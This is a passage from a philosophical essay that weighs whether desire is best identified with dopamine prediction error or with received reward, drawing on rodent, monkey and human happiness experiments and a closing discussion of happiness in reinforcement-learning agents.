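Joe Paton, who ran the same tests, replies that prediction-error models with suitable settings can explain most of the data. He thinks Jeong and colleagues have refuted only one version of the account. Namboodiri answers that animals can't be using a different algorithm for each paper. This seems a reasonable complaint about models that researchers adjust after seeing the results.

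A better defence comes from an experiment by Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Mice first learned that an odour predicted a reward. The researchers then gave them extra rewards between trials. If these came without warning, the mice licked less in anticipation after the odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. If another cue signalled the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed.

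Qian and colleagues found that the retrospective model couldn't account for this difference, but that a temporal-difference model could if it represented the time between trials in a suitable way. Neural networks that they trained by temporal-difference learning developed a similar representation by themselves, so needing one doesn't prove Namboodiri's point about flexibility. The result doesn't explain the growing response to random sugar, but it makes it hard to treat the retrospective model as a complete replacement for the temporal-difference model.

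Another argument concerns dopamine levels that ramp up as an animal approaches a reward. Researchers first reported these ramps in rodents in 2013, and they look more like value than like error. If dopamine carried value, that would support the expected-reward view. Kim, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Dopamine Signals across Timescales*, tested the idea by suddenly moving mice forward along a virtual track. A value signal should step up to the level appropriate to the new position, while an error signal should show a brief burst because value has jumped. They observed a brief burst, as the error account predicts. That account can also explain the ordinary ramps if the mouse's estimate of value rises increasingly steeply as the mouse nears the reward.

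Joshua Dudman and Luke Coddington argue that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns. They point out that well-trained animals usually still have some dopamine response to an expected reward, whereas a perfect prediction error signal would be zero. In trained monkeys, for example, 9% of neurons still responded to juice. Such responses are a problem for the claim that dopamine is exactly δ, though an animal that can't time a reward perfectly should still have some prediction error.

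### Errors that aren't about reward

Even if dopamine carries prediction errors, they may not all be errors about reward. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, recorded dopamine neurons in rats while changing either the number or the flavour of the drops they got. As expected, the neurons fired more for extra drops, but they also fired more when only the flavour changed.

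*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which researchers triggered dopamine while rats were learning how events went together, sometimes with no reward involved. The rats associated the cues before the stimulation with the particular events that came next, but the cues did not acquire value.

This suggests that Steinberg and colleagues' rats may have gone to the port because the lamp made them think of sugar, not because the lamp had acquired a value of its own. But *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) describes monkeys that saw one picture before juice and another before juice plus dopamine stimulation. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, they came to prefer the picture paired with stimulation. Perhaps dopamine can teach an animal both what comes next and how good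 it is.

Consistent with this, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) had already found, in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, that rats' dopamine neurons respond to cues that have never preceded a reward if the rat can infer that they lead to one. So the expectation used to compute the prediction error can depend on what an animal has inferred, as well as on the rewards that have followed a cue. The simple critic in Barto's learner makes no such inferences.

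Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a movement-based prediction error in mice learning to make different choices after different sounds. Dopamine at the back of the striatum tracked the difference between the action a mouse took and the one it was predicted to take. This signal strengthened whatever pairing of sound and action the mouse repeated, whether or not that pairing was rewarded. It couldn't support learning from reward without the ordinary reward prediction error. A signal like this might help explain how people acquire habits they don't care about.

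The most recent reviews retain the older findings. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025) focuses on learning associations that go beyond value, but accepts that dopamine is closely tied to value-based errors. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) still calls the original match between neurons and theory remarkable.

These findings create a problem for any reward theory that defines reward as whatever drives learning. A surprising flavour and an unusual movement also drive learning, but a rat needn't want either. The theory therefore needs a way to distinguish reward learning from other kinds. Defining it as learning about things the animal desires would be circular, and the involvement of dopamine doesn't distinguish it either. One option is to use the actor and critic, and define reward as whatever raises the value of the states that lead to it and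 makes the actions that lead to it more likely. This would exclude a change to a flavour that the animal likes no better.

### What a reward theory can assume about dopamine

A reward theorist can rely on the basic recordings, which both sides of the dispute accept. In simple tasks, many dopamine neurons respond strongly to surprising rewards, respond less once an animal expects them, and come to respond to cues. The Transmitter reports that even Erin Calipari, who doubts the error account, sees nothing wrong with the original data. A reward theorist can also assume that a well-timed burst of firing in these neurons causes learning, since several laboratories have shown this by triggering such bursts.

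Received reward therefore differs from the dopamine response. If they were the same, a trained monkey would stop getting any reward from its juice once it had learned to expect the juice. A theorist who says that desires are links to received reward has to place that reward earlier in the process, in the scattered inputs that Tian and colleagues recorded.

A reward theory of desire doesn't require that every dopamine burst be a reward prediction error, or that brains use the exact temporal-difference formula, and it would be risky to assume either. If Jeong and colleagues' retrospective model is right, something must still make sugar meaningful to a mouse before it looks back for the cause, and a reward theorist could try to identify the desire for sugar with that. The prediction-error view is more vulnerable, because on the retrospective model the dopamine system might contain no reward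 prediction error for a desire to consist in.

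## The case for prediction error, and where it fails

If dopamine does carry the prediction error, at least in simple tasks, there is a short argument for identifying the error with desire. On a reward theory, something is a reward if it triggers a learning signal, and a desire is the common cause, in the brain, of learning, action and pleasure. In animals the learning signal is a burst of dopamine, and dopamine also affects action and seems closely connected to pleasure. So the burst looks like that common cause.

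In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan defends the premise about reward. When someone treats P as a reward, she tends to repeat what led to P, to enjoy P, and to produce a learning signal in her brain. Tan thinks that only the signal is essential to reward, because it can occur without the other effects and can explain them when they do occur. Part of the evidence is a 2001 experiment by Bao, Chan and Merzenich, who played rats a tone of a certain pitch and then stimulated their dopamine neurons. The rats' auditory cortex reorganized to process that pitch better, but it did not reorganize when the experimenters blocked the dopamine receptors there. Dopamine therefore seems to cause at least some of the learning that ordinary rewards cause.

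Like Arpaly and Schroeder, Tan holds that to desire P is to be disposed to constitute P as a reward. Tan doesn't take the further step of identifying the desire with the dopamine signal itself.

### Morillo's theory

Carolyn Morillo said this in 1990. Her argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, starts from the idea that desires explain actions non-trivially. If Nora's desire for tea were only her disposition to get tea, citing the desire would explain her trip to the kitchen about as little as a pill's tendency to make people sleepy explains why they fall asleep. So a desire must be distinct from action.

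Morillo drew on neuroscience to argue that desires are episodes of pleasure. She equated the release of dopamine with pleasure, and held that these releases combine with beliefs to start actions, which is the role of a desire.

She had some evidence for equating dopamine with pleasure. The reward system is active when people feel pleasure, and drugs or electrodes that stimulate it can cause pleasure. But we'd expect both facts if dopamine were merely one normal cause of pleasure. There is also evidence that something other than pleasure can start an action. Tan describes an experiment in which Berridge and Valenstein made rats eat by stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in feeding. The rats kept eating, but they didn't lick their paws or move their tongues the way rats do when they like a taste.

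Carruthers groups Morillo's later work with theories that treat pleasure as a felt quality that attracts us by itself. He objects that pleasure can be unconscious, as when the gut sends signals about sugar and fat to lower parts of the brain. This objection does little to weaken Morillo's 1990 theory, since a release of dopamine could presumably go unfelt too.

Someone could also drop the claim about pleasure from Morillo's theory and hold that desires are the dopamine events that start actions, whether or not they feel good. This is close to the prediction-error view, but Morillo wrote a few years before neuroscientists matched dopamine to the prediction error. She identified desire with the release of dopamine and had no reason to describe that release as reward minus expectation. Adding the later finding to her theory gives the prediction-error view, but it is hard to find a philosopher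 who defends that view outright.

Mtshali's master's report, *On The Nature and Rationality of Desire* (2018), comes close to the prediction-error view. It describes desire as "whatever activates the reward system" and leads to repeated action. Mtshali plausibly means that an organism desires a thing if the thing causes a release of dopamine and the organism then repeats what it did, since the literal wording would identify Nora's desire with the cup of tea that activates her reward system. But this account concerns dopamine's response to rewards in general and doesn't single out prediction error.

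### Dopamine as what makes things wanted

The neuroscientific concept of incentive salience is closer to wanting than learning is. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson use the term for the property that turns something an animal likes into something it will work for, and they think dopamine attaches this property to objects and actions. McClure, Daw and Montague (2003) tried to unite this idea with the prediction error in *A computational substrate for incentive salience*.

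McClure and colleagues began with an experiment by Ikemoto and Panksepp, who trained rats to run along a one-armed maze to a bottle of sugar water. The experimenters then suppressed the rats' dopamine, either by inhibiting the neurons that release it or by blocking receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. The rats ran much more slowly, but drank as much as before when the experimenters moved them to the bottle. McClure and colleagues describe the rats as having kept "the same desire for the sucrose solution".

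In McClure and colleagues' model, a simulated rat considers one step at a time. It computes the prediction error that the step would produce, and takes the step with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(δ − b)))

where m sets how sharply the probability depends on the error, and b is the amount by which a drug lowers the dopamine signal. Suppose m is 2 and the step would produce an error of 0. Without the drug, the rat has a 50% chance of taking it. With b at 1, the chance drops to about 12%. The rat therefore dawdles, although the sugar at the end is worth exactly as much as it was.

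The model also explains a slower effect. In 1978, Wise and colleagues gave rats a low dose of a dopamine blocker, and at first the rats ran for food as usual. A week later, again on the drug, they slowed down trial by trial, much like rats that no longer got food for running. In the model, food that a rat fully expects produces no error, so the rat's dopamine neurons fire at their baseline rate. The drug weakens this baseline signal, which has the same effect as a negative error, so the rat's estimates of value sink a little on every run.

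On this account the error both drives the rat's learning and prompts it to act, which makes it a better candidate for desire than a signal that only drives learning. But McClure and colleagues identify incentive salience with expected future reward, not with the error. They propose that dopamine attaches this expectation to situations and uses it to guide the choice of actions. If incentive salience is desire, their proposal supports the expected-reward view more than the prediction-error view.

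All the steps open to the simulated rat start from the same place, so subtracting V(s) shifts their errors by the same amount and doesn't change which step comes out best. This makes it hard to accept the bolder claim that the error is itself the wanting, on the grounds that it moves the rat.

Suppose a rat has learned to run straight to the goal, where the reward is 1, and γ is 0.9. The last position before the goal has a value of 1, the one before that 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. For a rat at the position worth 0.9, a step forward would produce an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9, which is 0. A step back would produce an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or about −0.17. The rat goes forward because going back would be worse, and it can run towards the sugar without any positive error. (McClure and colleagues' simulated rats sometimes turn back, which lowers the values they learn and leaves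 a small positive error for going forward.) If the size of the error were the strength of the desire, a rat that knew its way perfectly would have no desire for the sugar it was running towards.

Researchers also dispute whether the two theories of dopamine are compatible. *Does Midbrain Dopaminergic Cell Firing Encode Reward Prediction Error?*, a textbook supplement from Oxford University Press, concludes that there is no simple way to reconcile them, and that each partly reflects the kind of experiment its supporters run. McClure and colleagues admit that their basic model doesn't explain why suppressing dopamine slowed the rats' running but not their drinking, since the rats needed both movements to get the sugar. They suggest that drinking is more automatic. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) argues that how much a cue attracts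 an animal depends both on what the animal has learned and on the state of its brain and body when it meets the cue again. An error computed only from learned values would leave out the animal's current state.

### Wanting what one already has

An old intuition about desire seems to favour the prediction error. Since Plato, many philosophers have thought that we can't desire what we already have. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in their *Introduction* to a collection on desire, call this the "death of desire" principle. Someone who wants to climb Mount Etna hasn't yet climbed it, and once she has, that desire is gone. The prediction error also fades as an animal comes to expect its reward.

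Some philosophers, including Chris Heathwood and Graham Oddie, reject the principle. A woman lying in a hot bath seems to want to be there, and she would resist being pulled out. A defender can reply that she wants to stay in the bath for the next few minutes, which she hasn't done yet. That may save the principle, but it also makes it less interesting, because we could want to go on having most of the things we have.

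Even if the principle is true, the error doesn't follow it, because the error depends on what one expected rather than on what one has. When an animal gets juice it did not expect, the error is largest just as the juice arrives, which is when the desire should end according to the principle. And at three o'clock Nora may be sure that she will have tea at four. She doesn't have the tea yet, so she can want it under the principle, and no doubt she does. But nothing about her afternoon is better than she predicted, so there is no error.

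The principle would fit the prediction error better in Nora's case if it said that we can't desire what we're sure of getting, but that seems false. A child who knows there will be presents in the morning can hardly wait for them. The stronger principle also wouldn't change the case of the surprising juice.

Lauria and Deonna describe a looser connection between desire and error, which they take to be the standard picture in neuroscience. Someone who wants a banana anticipates a reward and then compares it with the reward they get. On this picture, the error comes from that final comparison, after the desire has already had most of its effects.

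### The tea that Nora expects

The simplest objection to the prediction-error view is that people want things they fully expect. Nora's daily tea is as good as she predicted, so the first sip produces no error. If the error were her desire, she would have stopped wanting tea once she had drunk it regularly enough to predict how good it would be.

Nora still seems to want tea. People do carry on with routines they no longer care about, but habit would not explain why she goes out in the rain for a new packet when the tin is empty, or why she is glad to find one.

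A prediction-error theorist could say instead that her desire comes earlier in the day, when a clock or a passing thought reminds her of tea and the value she expects goes up. This reply works only if something raises her expectation, and on a fully predictable day nothing does. Even when a reminder produces a burst of dopamine, the burst ends before she has filled the kettle.

Now suppose that Nora reaches for the tin at four and finds it empty. Her error is negative, because she gets less than she predicted. If positive errors are desires, then negative ones ought to be aversions, or at least involve no desire. Yet she still wants tea as much as ever. Ignoring the sign and counting any large error as a strong desire wouldn't help, because a nasty surprise would then be a desire too.

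Because the error moves to the cue, it is also hard to say what the desire is for. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that Juan wanted his partner's smile because the smile, or something it signified, triggered the learning signal. But in an animal that has learned that a tone predicts juice, the tone triggers the signal and the juice doesn't. By the same test, the animal would have stopped wanting juice and begun to want the tone. If a light then regularly came before the tone, the animal would come to want the light instead.

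This is partly right. Diederen and Fletcher (2021), in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, suggest that the cue acquires some of the properties of the reward, and Zhang and colleagues say that cues with incentive salience have a "magnet-like" pull. A baker's sign, for example, can make a person slow down on the pavement. But this pull depends on what the cue predicts. If the juice stops coming, the error at the tone shrinks to zero over a few trials, while a surprising drop of juice would still produce a full error. The animal was interested in the tone because of the juice, not for the tone's own sake.

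A defender might trace the error at the tone back to the juice that gave the tone its value, and say that the desire was for juice. This gives the right answer, but it does so because the juice supplied the received reward, r, from which the animal learned the tone's value. On this proposal, received reward determines what the desire is for, as it does on the reward view.

### The dispositional reply

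All these objections treat the desire as an actual error, and an actual error is brief. The bursts in Schultz and colleagues' monkeys lasted only a fraction of a second, while Nora wants tea even when she is asleep. Holding, as some philosophers do, that only occurrent desires are real would not fully remove the problem, because even occurrent desires usually last longer than a burst. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who has got up to make breakfast may keep thinking longingly of bed the whole time.

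An allergy is a better comparison for desire. A person with a peanut allergy has it all year, not only while her face is swelling. A prediction-error theorist can likewise say that to desire P is to be *disposed* to produce a positive error if P comes about unexpectedly. Nora has that disposition while she sleeps and as she stares into the empty tin. She also has it on the hundredth day of drinking the same tea, because an unexpected cup would still produce an error.

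The trouble is that this disposition measures received reward. If Nora expects nothing, V(s) is 0. If nothing further follows from the tea, V(s′) is 0 too. Then δ = r + 0 − 0, which is just r. We reach the same answer without assuming that she expects nothing. Let her expectation be any amount, V(s), and compare the error if she gets tea with the error if she gets nothing:

(r − V(s)) − (0 − V(s)) = r

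Nora's expectation cancels out, so a cup of tea adds the same amount to the learning signal however much or little she expects. Eshel and colleagues found the same pattern in mice given larger and smaller drops of water. Whatever connects representing tea with received reward in Nora's brain gives her this disposition, and on the reward view that connection is her desire.

The two views could still differ over cues. An unexpected tone produces a positive error in a trained animal, because V(s′) is 1 even though r is 0. Finding a banknote in the street also produces a positive error. As it stands, the dispositional definition counts both as objects of intrinsic desire. To exclude them, the theorist has to require that the error come from r and not from a rise in expected value. With that requirement, the definition picks out exactly the same things as the reward view, and to the same degree.

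The two views might also disagree about a brain that can't produce errors. Ikemoto and Panksepp's rats had their dopamine suppressed, but the connection between sugar and reward was presumably intact. If the drug removed their disposition to produce an error, the dispositional view implies that they no longer desired sugar, which is hard to reconcile with how much they drank. A theorist can reply that the drug only masked the disposition, just as foam packing keeps a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. This reply seems right, but it leaves no case in which the two views disagree about whether an animal desires something.

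They would still differ over whether the word "desire" names the disposition or the connection that explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar choice about standing desires and finds it truer to ordinary thinking to give the name to the underlying state. Preferring the other usage isn't a mistake about the brain. But the dispositional reply no longer gives prediction error any advantage over reward, because the reply works by removing the effect of the prediction.

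### What an error signal is about

Nora's desire is about tea, but there is reason to doubt that a prediction error could be about tea or juice. Nicholas Shea argues in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* that error signals represent something about the learner's own representations (a 2014 post of the same title on the blog Common Currencies summarizes the paper).

The post explains the idea with a price tag, which represents what an object costs. If I say that a dot-matrix printer produced the tag, I am talking about the tag but not its content. If I say that the price is lower than last week, I am talking about the tag's content, which is metarepresentation. Shea counts a signal as a metarepresentation if its correctness depends on the content of another representation.

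He thinks prediction errors pass this test. An error's descriptive content is that the learner's estimate of an action's reward differs from the feedback by a certain amount, and its imperative content is to revise the estimate up or down in proportion. For a rat that expects 0.4 from pressing a bar and receives 1, the content would be roughly that the estimate is 0.6 too low and should go up.

That content doesn't include food. A rat that expected a reward of 0.2 from some other action and got 0.8 from warmth would have an error of the same size, with the same kind of content about a different estimate. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* points out that the learner Shea discusses has only one number for the expected reward of each behaviour, and the error indicates that this number is inaccurate. Nothing in such a learner represents what causes the reward.

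The error signal's imperative content fits desire no better. Philosophers often compare desires to commands because both are fulfilled when the world changes to match them. A desire for juice is satisfied when there is juice. On Shea's account, the command in an error signal is satisfied when the learner revises its estimate of reward, and an animal could revise its estimate perfectly and still be thirsty. If the signal were a desire, it would be a desire for a more accurate estimate of reward, and it would be odd to attribute that desire to a rat.

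Figdor offers an alternative to Shea's account in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, denying that prediction errors are representations and describing them as internal evaluations that help a system adjust to what happens. This doesn't support the prediction-error view, even though many philosophers think of desires as positive evaluations, because Figdor's evaluations compare what happens with what the system predicted. Someone who wants tea evaluates it positively even when it is exactly as good as she predicted, but the prediction error is then zero.

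Dopamine may also carry more information than the error signal in Shea's simple learner. Takahashi and colleagues found a dopamine response in rats when only the flavour of their drops changed, so some errors may concern particular flavours. But those errors would still concern a mismatch between the actual and predicted flavours, and they would disappear once the rat got used to the change, even if it still liked the new flavour better.

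The prediction-error theorist's best option is probably to say that a desire for juice has two parts, a representation of juice and the error it triggers. This gives the desire an object, but the object comes entirely from the representation, and the error still vanishes once the animal expects the juice. For the desire to persist then, the representation would have to stay connected to something that expectation doesn't cancel, and the only term in the formula that fits is r.

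## The case for reward itself, with prediction error assigned to pleasure

Schroeder knew that dopamine neurons signal errors, but he didn't identify desire with the error. In the definition Tan quotes, Schroeder says that someone who intrinsically desires P can represent P and uses that ability "to constitute P as a reward". Tan takes that phrase to mean that P tends to contribute to a learning signal. So if Nora wants tea for its own sake, her brain can represent that she is having tea, and that representation tends to contribute to the signal that drives her learning.

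Nora can have this capacity and this tendency while she is asleep. Pober quotes Schroeder's claim that "to desire is to be so organized that" representations of the desired thing would contribute to reward signals if they occurred. Pober compares this arrangement to a light bulb with a switch, where representing tea flips the switch and the learning signal is the light coming on. The bulb and its wiring are still there when the light is off. He adds that the arrangement isn't itself a disposition, though it may explain one, just as wiring explains why a bulb tends to light up.

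Nora's desire is therefore a standing link from a representation of tea into the calculation of δ, rather than a reward or an error that occurs at a particular moment.

The word "contribute" lets the theory count Nora as wanting tea that she fully expects. Even her hundredth cup contributes to the prediction error, which would be negative without the tea and is zero with it. Similarly, a passenger who boards a bus as another gets off contributes to the number of people on board, even though the number stays the same.

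Leonard Katz's review of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes where Schroeder thinks these links are. Representations of outside objects, such as a cup of tea, involve the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Representations of the body's condition are in the lateral hypothalamus. Both regions send signals to the dopamine cells in the midbrain, so the desires are upstream of the dopamine. But Tian and colleagues' recordings suggest that there may be no single place along the way where the brain represents reward before subtracting expectation.

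### Why the animal doesn't desire the tone

A representation can contribute to the prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), through any of its three terms. It can supply reward, raise the value of the state the animal is entering, or change the value of the state it is about to leave. Juice contributes through r. A tone that has come to predict juice contributes through V(s′), and in a trained animal it contributes just as much as the juice does. If desiring something only required its representation to contribute to the learning signal, the animal would desire the tone for its own sake.

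According to Katz, Schroeder also holds that a representation is an intrinsic desire only if it can keep sending reward signals independently of its continued association with representations of other things. The representation of the tone doesn't meet this requirement, because the tone's value fades once juice stops following it.

The requirement has to concern what happens when the association breaks, not just how long a contribution lasts, because the tone can keep its value for a long time in a learner that doesn't want it for its own sake. A learner with a learning rate of 0.01 would still give the tone a value of about 0.37 after a hundred trials without juice. A learner that never heard the tone again would have no chance to correct the tone's value, and would keep it indefinitely.

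The same result follows without imagining a broken association. In the juice example, with γ at 1, the error at the tone is V(tone) − 0 and the error at the juice is 1 − V(tone). The tone adds V(tone) to the first error and subtracts it from the second, so its net contribution over the trial is zero. The juice adds 1, which nothing later cancels, so the errors sum to the reward. A theorist who counts net contributions will therefore always be left with r, as long as the trial begins and ends in states of zero value. Schroeder doesn't put it this way, but the calculation supports his requirement.

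So the link that counts as a desire has to enter the calculation at r, the received reward. Pober objects that received reward comes too late to move anyone to act. This objection applies to reward's role in motivation but not to its use in determining what a desire is for.

Schroeder's requirement makes new desires hard to explain. On his account, a baby who regularly gets a bottle when its mother appears can come to want her presence for its own sake, even if the desire began with an association, provided it no longer depends on one. But in Barto's learner, her presence would only acquire value, because the rule V(s) ← V(s) + αδ changes estimates of value, not rewards. If the bottles stopped, that value would fade like the tone's. For the baby to keep wanting her presence, a new link to r would have to form.

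Pober accepts that an animal can come to desire a cue intrinsically, and refers to work by Peter Railton on how this happens. It seems to happen in people. A miser may start by valuing coins for what they buy and end up delighted by coins that no shop accepts. The reward view can describe this change as the growth of a new link to r, but to explain it, the view needs a second kind of learning that the temporal-difference formula doesn't include.

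### Pleasure as a sense of how one's desires are doing

Schroeder assigns prediction error the psychological role of pleasure. In *Pleasure, Displeasure, and Representation*, Schroeder (2001) proposed that pleasure and displeasure represent changes in how well one's intrinsic desires are being satisfied overall, much as visual experiences represent colours and shapes. In *Unexpected pleasure* (2008), he argues that the capacity to feel pleased and displeased is literally a sense.

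This sense detects a net change, because people have many desires at once. If Nora's tea is slightly better than she expected, but her sister rings with terrible news, the net change is for the worse and Nora feels bad. Schroeder thinks that all pleasures lie on one scale, with displeasure at the other end, as warmth and cold do. The pleasure of proving a theorem and the pleasure of sex are very different experiences, but he says that, as pleasures, they differ only in intensity and in how they unfold over time. He compares this to loudness, since a horrifying artillery bombardment and an enjoyable rock concert can be equally loud.

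The philosopher William Lycan pointed out to Schroeder a use of coin tosses that fits this theory well. Someone who can't decide between two options assigns each to a side of a coin and tosses it. If the result disappoints her, she has learned that she wanted the other option. On Schroeder's theory, her disappointment is evidence about her desires in the way a visual experience is evidence about the room. The example doesn't refute a pleasure-based theory of desire, though, because her disappointment could also reveal a disposition to be disappointed.

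A change must be measured from a baseline. In 2001, Schroeder had no definite view of what sets the baseline, but suggested an average over the "not-too-recent, not-too-distant past". According to Katz, the baseline in the 2004 book is prior expectation, which makes pleasure correspond to the prediction error.

Expected reward and average past reward are similar baselines when there are no cues. Suppose a learner predicts the next reward using the error r − V, so that each update replaces V with (1 − α)V + αr. If α is 0.5, the expectation is half the latest reward, plus a quarter of the one before, plus an eighth of the one before that, and so on, which makes it a weighted average of past rewards. A cue can make the two baselines differ. If Nora has had a dull week and learns that she will get a bonus on Friday, her expectation rises at once, while her average stays low until the money arrives.

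Schroeder assigns prediction error to pleasure. This explains why Nora is pleased when she finds a new packet of tea, since her prospects have improved. It also explains why the empty tin annoys her without removing her desire for tea, and why her first cup of a new tea may delight her more than her hundredth, even if she wants tea just as much by then.

Nora's pleasure at finding the packet, however, fits awkwardly with the view that pleasure represents desire satisfaction. She hasn't drunk any tea yet, so her desire for tea is no better satisfied than before. Schroeder could treat her pleasure as a misrepresentation, as he does the pleasures of imagination and memory. But Nora isn't under any illusion, and her situation really has improved. It would be more plausible to say that pleasure represents things as going better than expected, by the standard of one's desires, whether the improvement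 is a reward or news of one.

Someone might also object that people enjoy things without being aware of representing their desires. Behme suggests a reply in a 2005 review of the book, also titled *Three Faces of Desire*. Someone who is conscious of the water around her is conscious of H₂O, even if she has never heard of H₂O. Likewise, she could be conscious of an increase in desire satisfaction without recognising it as one. The reply works if Schroeder is right about what pleasure is, but it gives no reason to think he is.

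Schroeder relies partly on anatomy to link dopamine to pleasure. He says that dopamine normally causes pleasure by reaching the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that he regards as the seat of pleasure. Katz thinks the evidence for this is selective. In one study, patients with surgical damage to the cingulate cortex did not lose feeling, as Schroeder's account suggests they would. Their feelings became unstable, sometimes with more positive and more negative emotion than before. Katz also cites a finding that 14% of midbrain dopamine neurons respond to unpleasant stimuli, at least when the animal has some prospect of controlling them. A region that received such a mixed signal wouldn't automatically be a sense organ for desire satisfaction.

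### Asking people how happy they are

*A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014) provides better evidence for connecting the error with feeling. The researchers gave 26 people £20 each and scanned their brains while each made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble. If someone chose the gamble, the result appeared six seconds later. After every two or three choices, participants rated how happy they were at that moment by moving a cursor along a line, and the researchers converted its position to a scale from 0 to 100.

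On average, people finished with £28.51, but they were no happier for it. Their average rating was 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet their happiness wasn't constant, and typically changed by about 17 points from one rating to the next. Rutledge and colleagues explained these changes with the following model:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ f^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ f^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ f^(t−j) RPEⱼ

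The sums run over all trials j up to the present one, t. CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it. EV is the average payoff of the gamble, if the person chose that, and RPE is the prediction error, which is the actual payoff minus that average. The forgetting factor, f, is between 0 and 1 and makes older trials count for less. Its average was 0.61, so £1 won five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of £1 won just now. The model accounted for about 47% of the variation in a typical person's ratings.

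All three kinds of event made people happier, but a pound of prediction error had more effect than a pound of expected value. In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) give the weights as 0.52 for certain rewards, 0.35 for expected value and 0.8 for prediction error. Suppose someone wins a gamble that pays £2 or nothing with equal chances. The expected value is £1 and the prediction error is £1, so the gamble adds 0.35 + 0.8, or 1.15, to the person's predicted happiness. If the gamble had paid £2 or £1 with equal chances, the expected value would have been £1.50 and the error £0.50, so winning the same £2 would have added only about 0.93.

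The unequal weights support the view that expectation affects happiness. When a gamble appears, it produces a positive prediction error equal to its expected value, and when it pays out, it produces an error equal to the payoff minus that value. If the two errors had equal weights, the expected value would cancel, and happiness after the outcome would depend only on the money won. Rutledge and colleagues' finding that prediction errors make people happy is therefore not enough to favour expectation, because a theory on which reward alone makes people happy also predicts it.

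They tested this directly in another experiment with 21 people. After half the gambles, people learned only that the outcome had been added to their total, not what it was. Higher expectations made people happier even when they never learned the outcome. When they did learn it, a larger payoff made them happier and a higher earlier expectation made them less happy, which fits a prediction error because the error is the payoff minus the expectation. In a separate experiment, 22 people could see their total earnings all the time, and the original results held. So people were probably not just rating how much they thought they had won.

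Rutledge and colleagues then put a shorter version on smartphones, and 18,420 people gave more than 200,000 ratings. When the researchers divided the data into 92 groups, all three weights were positive in every group, and prediction error outweighed expected value in all but one. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that a preregistered replication mostly confirmed the results (Vanhasbroeck and colleagues, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, 2021). There is also some evidence that dopamine is involved. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes a later experiment in which a drug that raised dopamine levels increased the effect of prediction errors on happiness.

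The brain scans only partly support Schroeder's view. Activity in the ventral striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine, varied with the same quantities as happiness did and predicted later happiness ratings. But it was unrelated to people's happiness at the moment they rated it. Their happiness was instead related to activity in the right anterior insula, which isn't where Schroeder locates pleasure.

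A later experiment raises a problem for him. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet on races between two cars. The prize for each car varied at random and was visible before the choice, but people had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. This design separates errors in predicting the probability of winning from errors in predicting the reward. Suppose someone thinks her car has an 80% chance of winning, and it wins. Her probability error is 0.2 whatever the prize, but her reward error is 2 points if the prize is 10 points and 18 points if it is 90.

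Happiness followed the error about probability more closely than the reward error, whether the better car stayed the same or switched every 20 races. People took the size of the prizes into account when they chose, so they presumably wanted more points. If pleasure represents an increase in desire satisfaction, an unexpected 90 points should please them more than an unexpected 10. Perhaps they also wanted to pick winners, and that desire mattered more to how they felt. Schroeder could accept this explanation, but the experiment gives no independent reason to believe it.

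Another gap between these ratings and Schroeder's theory is that he is explaining pleasure, while the experiments measure happiness. The ratings concern someone's overall state and reflect several recent trials, whereas a pleasure can be over in a second. People also presumably want the money on the screen as a means to other things. The experiments make it credible that expectation affects how good an outcome feels, but they don't establish that pleasure is the prediction error.

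### Happiness without pleasure, and pleasure without happiness

Daswani and Leike propose that an artificial learner's happiness is its temporal-difference error. They set aside whether such a learner is conscious and ask only which of its quantities behaves most like happiness. Unlike Schroeder, they equate pleasure with the reward rather than with this error.

Part of their argument concerns what happens when an engineer adds a constant to every reward. Suppose the constant is 1, the learner goes on forever, and γ is 0.9. Once the learner has adjusted, every state is worth 10 more than before, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on add up to 10. The change in the error is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10, which is 0. The learner faces the same choices with the same relative merits, so it would be odd if it had become much happier. If happiness were reward, it would have. (The reward view of desire doesn't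 face this problem, because representing a particular thing still adds the same amount to r as it did before.)

They also divide the error into two parts, which they call payout and good news. In their example, Mary is on a budget flight when an attendant gives her a free drink. Just as she starts to drink it, she hears that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that the total error is negative. She gets some pleasure from the drink, but she is unhappy.

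Daswani and Leike prove that a learner which knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. It can still have good and bad luck, but they balance out on average, and in a world without chance its happiness is always zero. A learner that persistently underestimated everything would be happy at every step, though Daswani and Leike acknowledge that it wouldn't take any sensible actions. Such a learner seems constantly and mistakenly surprised rather than happy.

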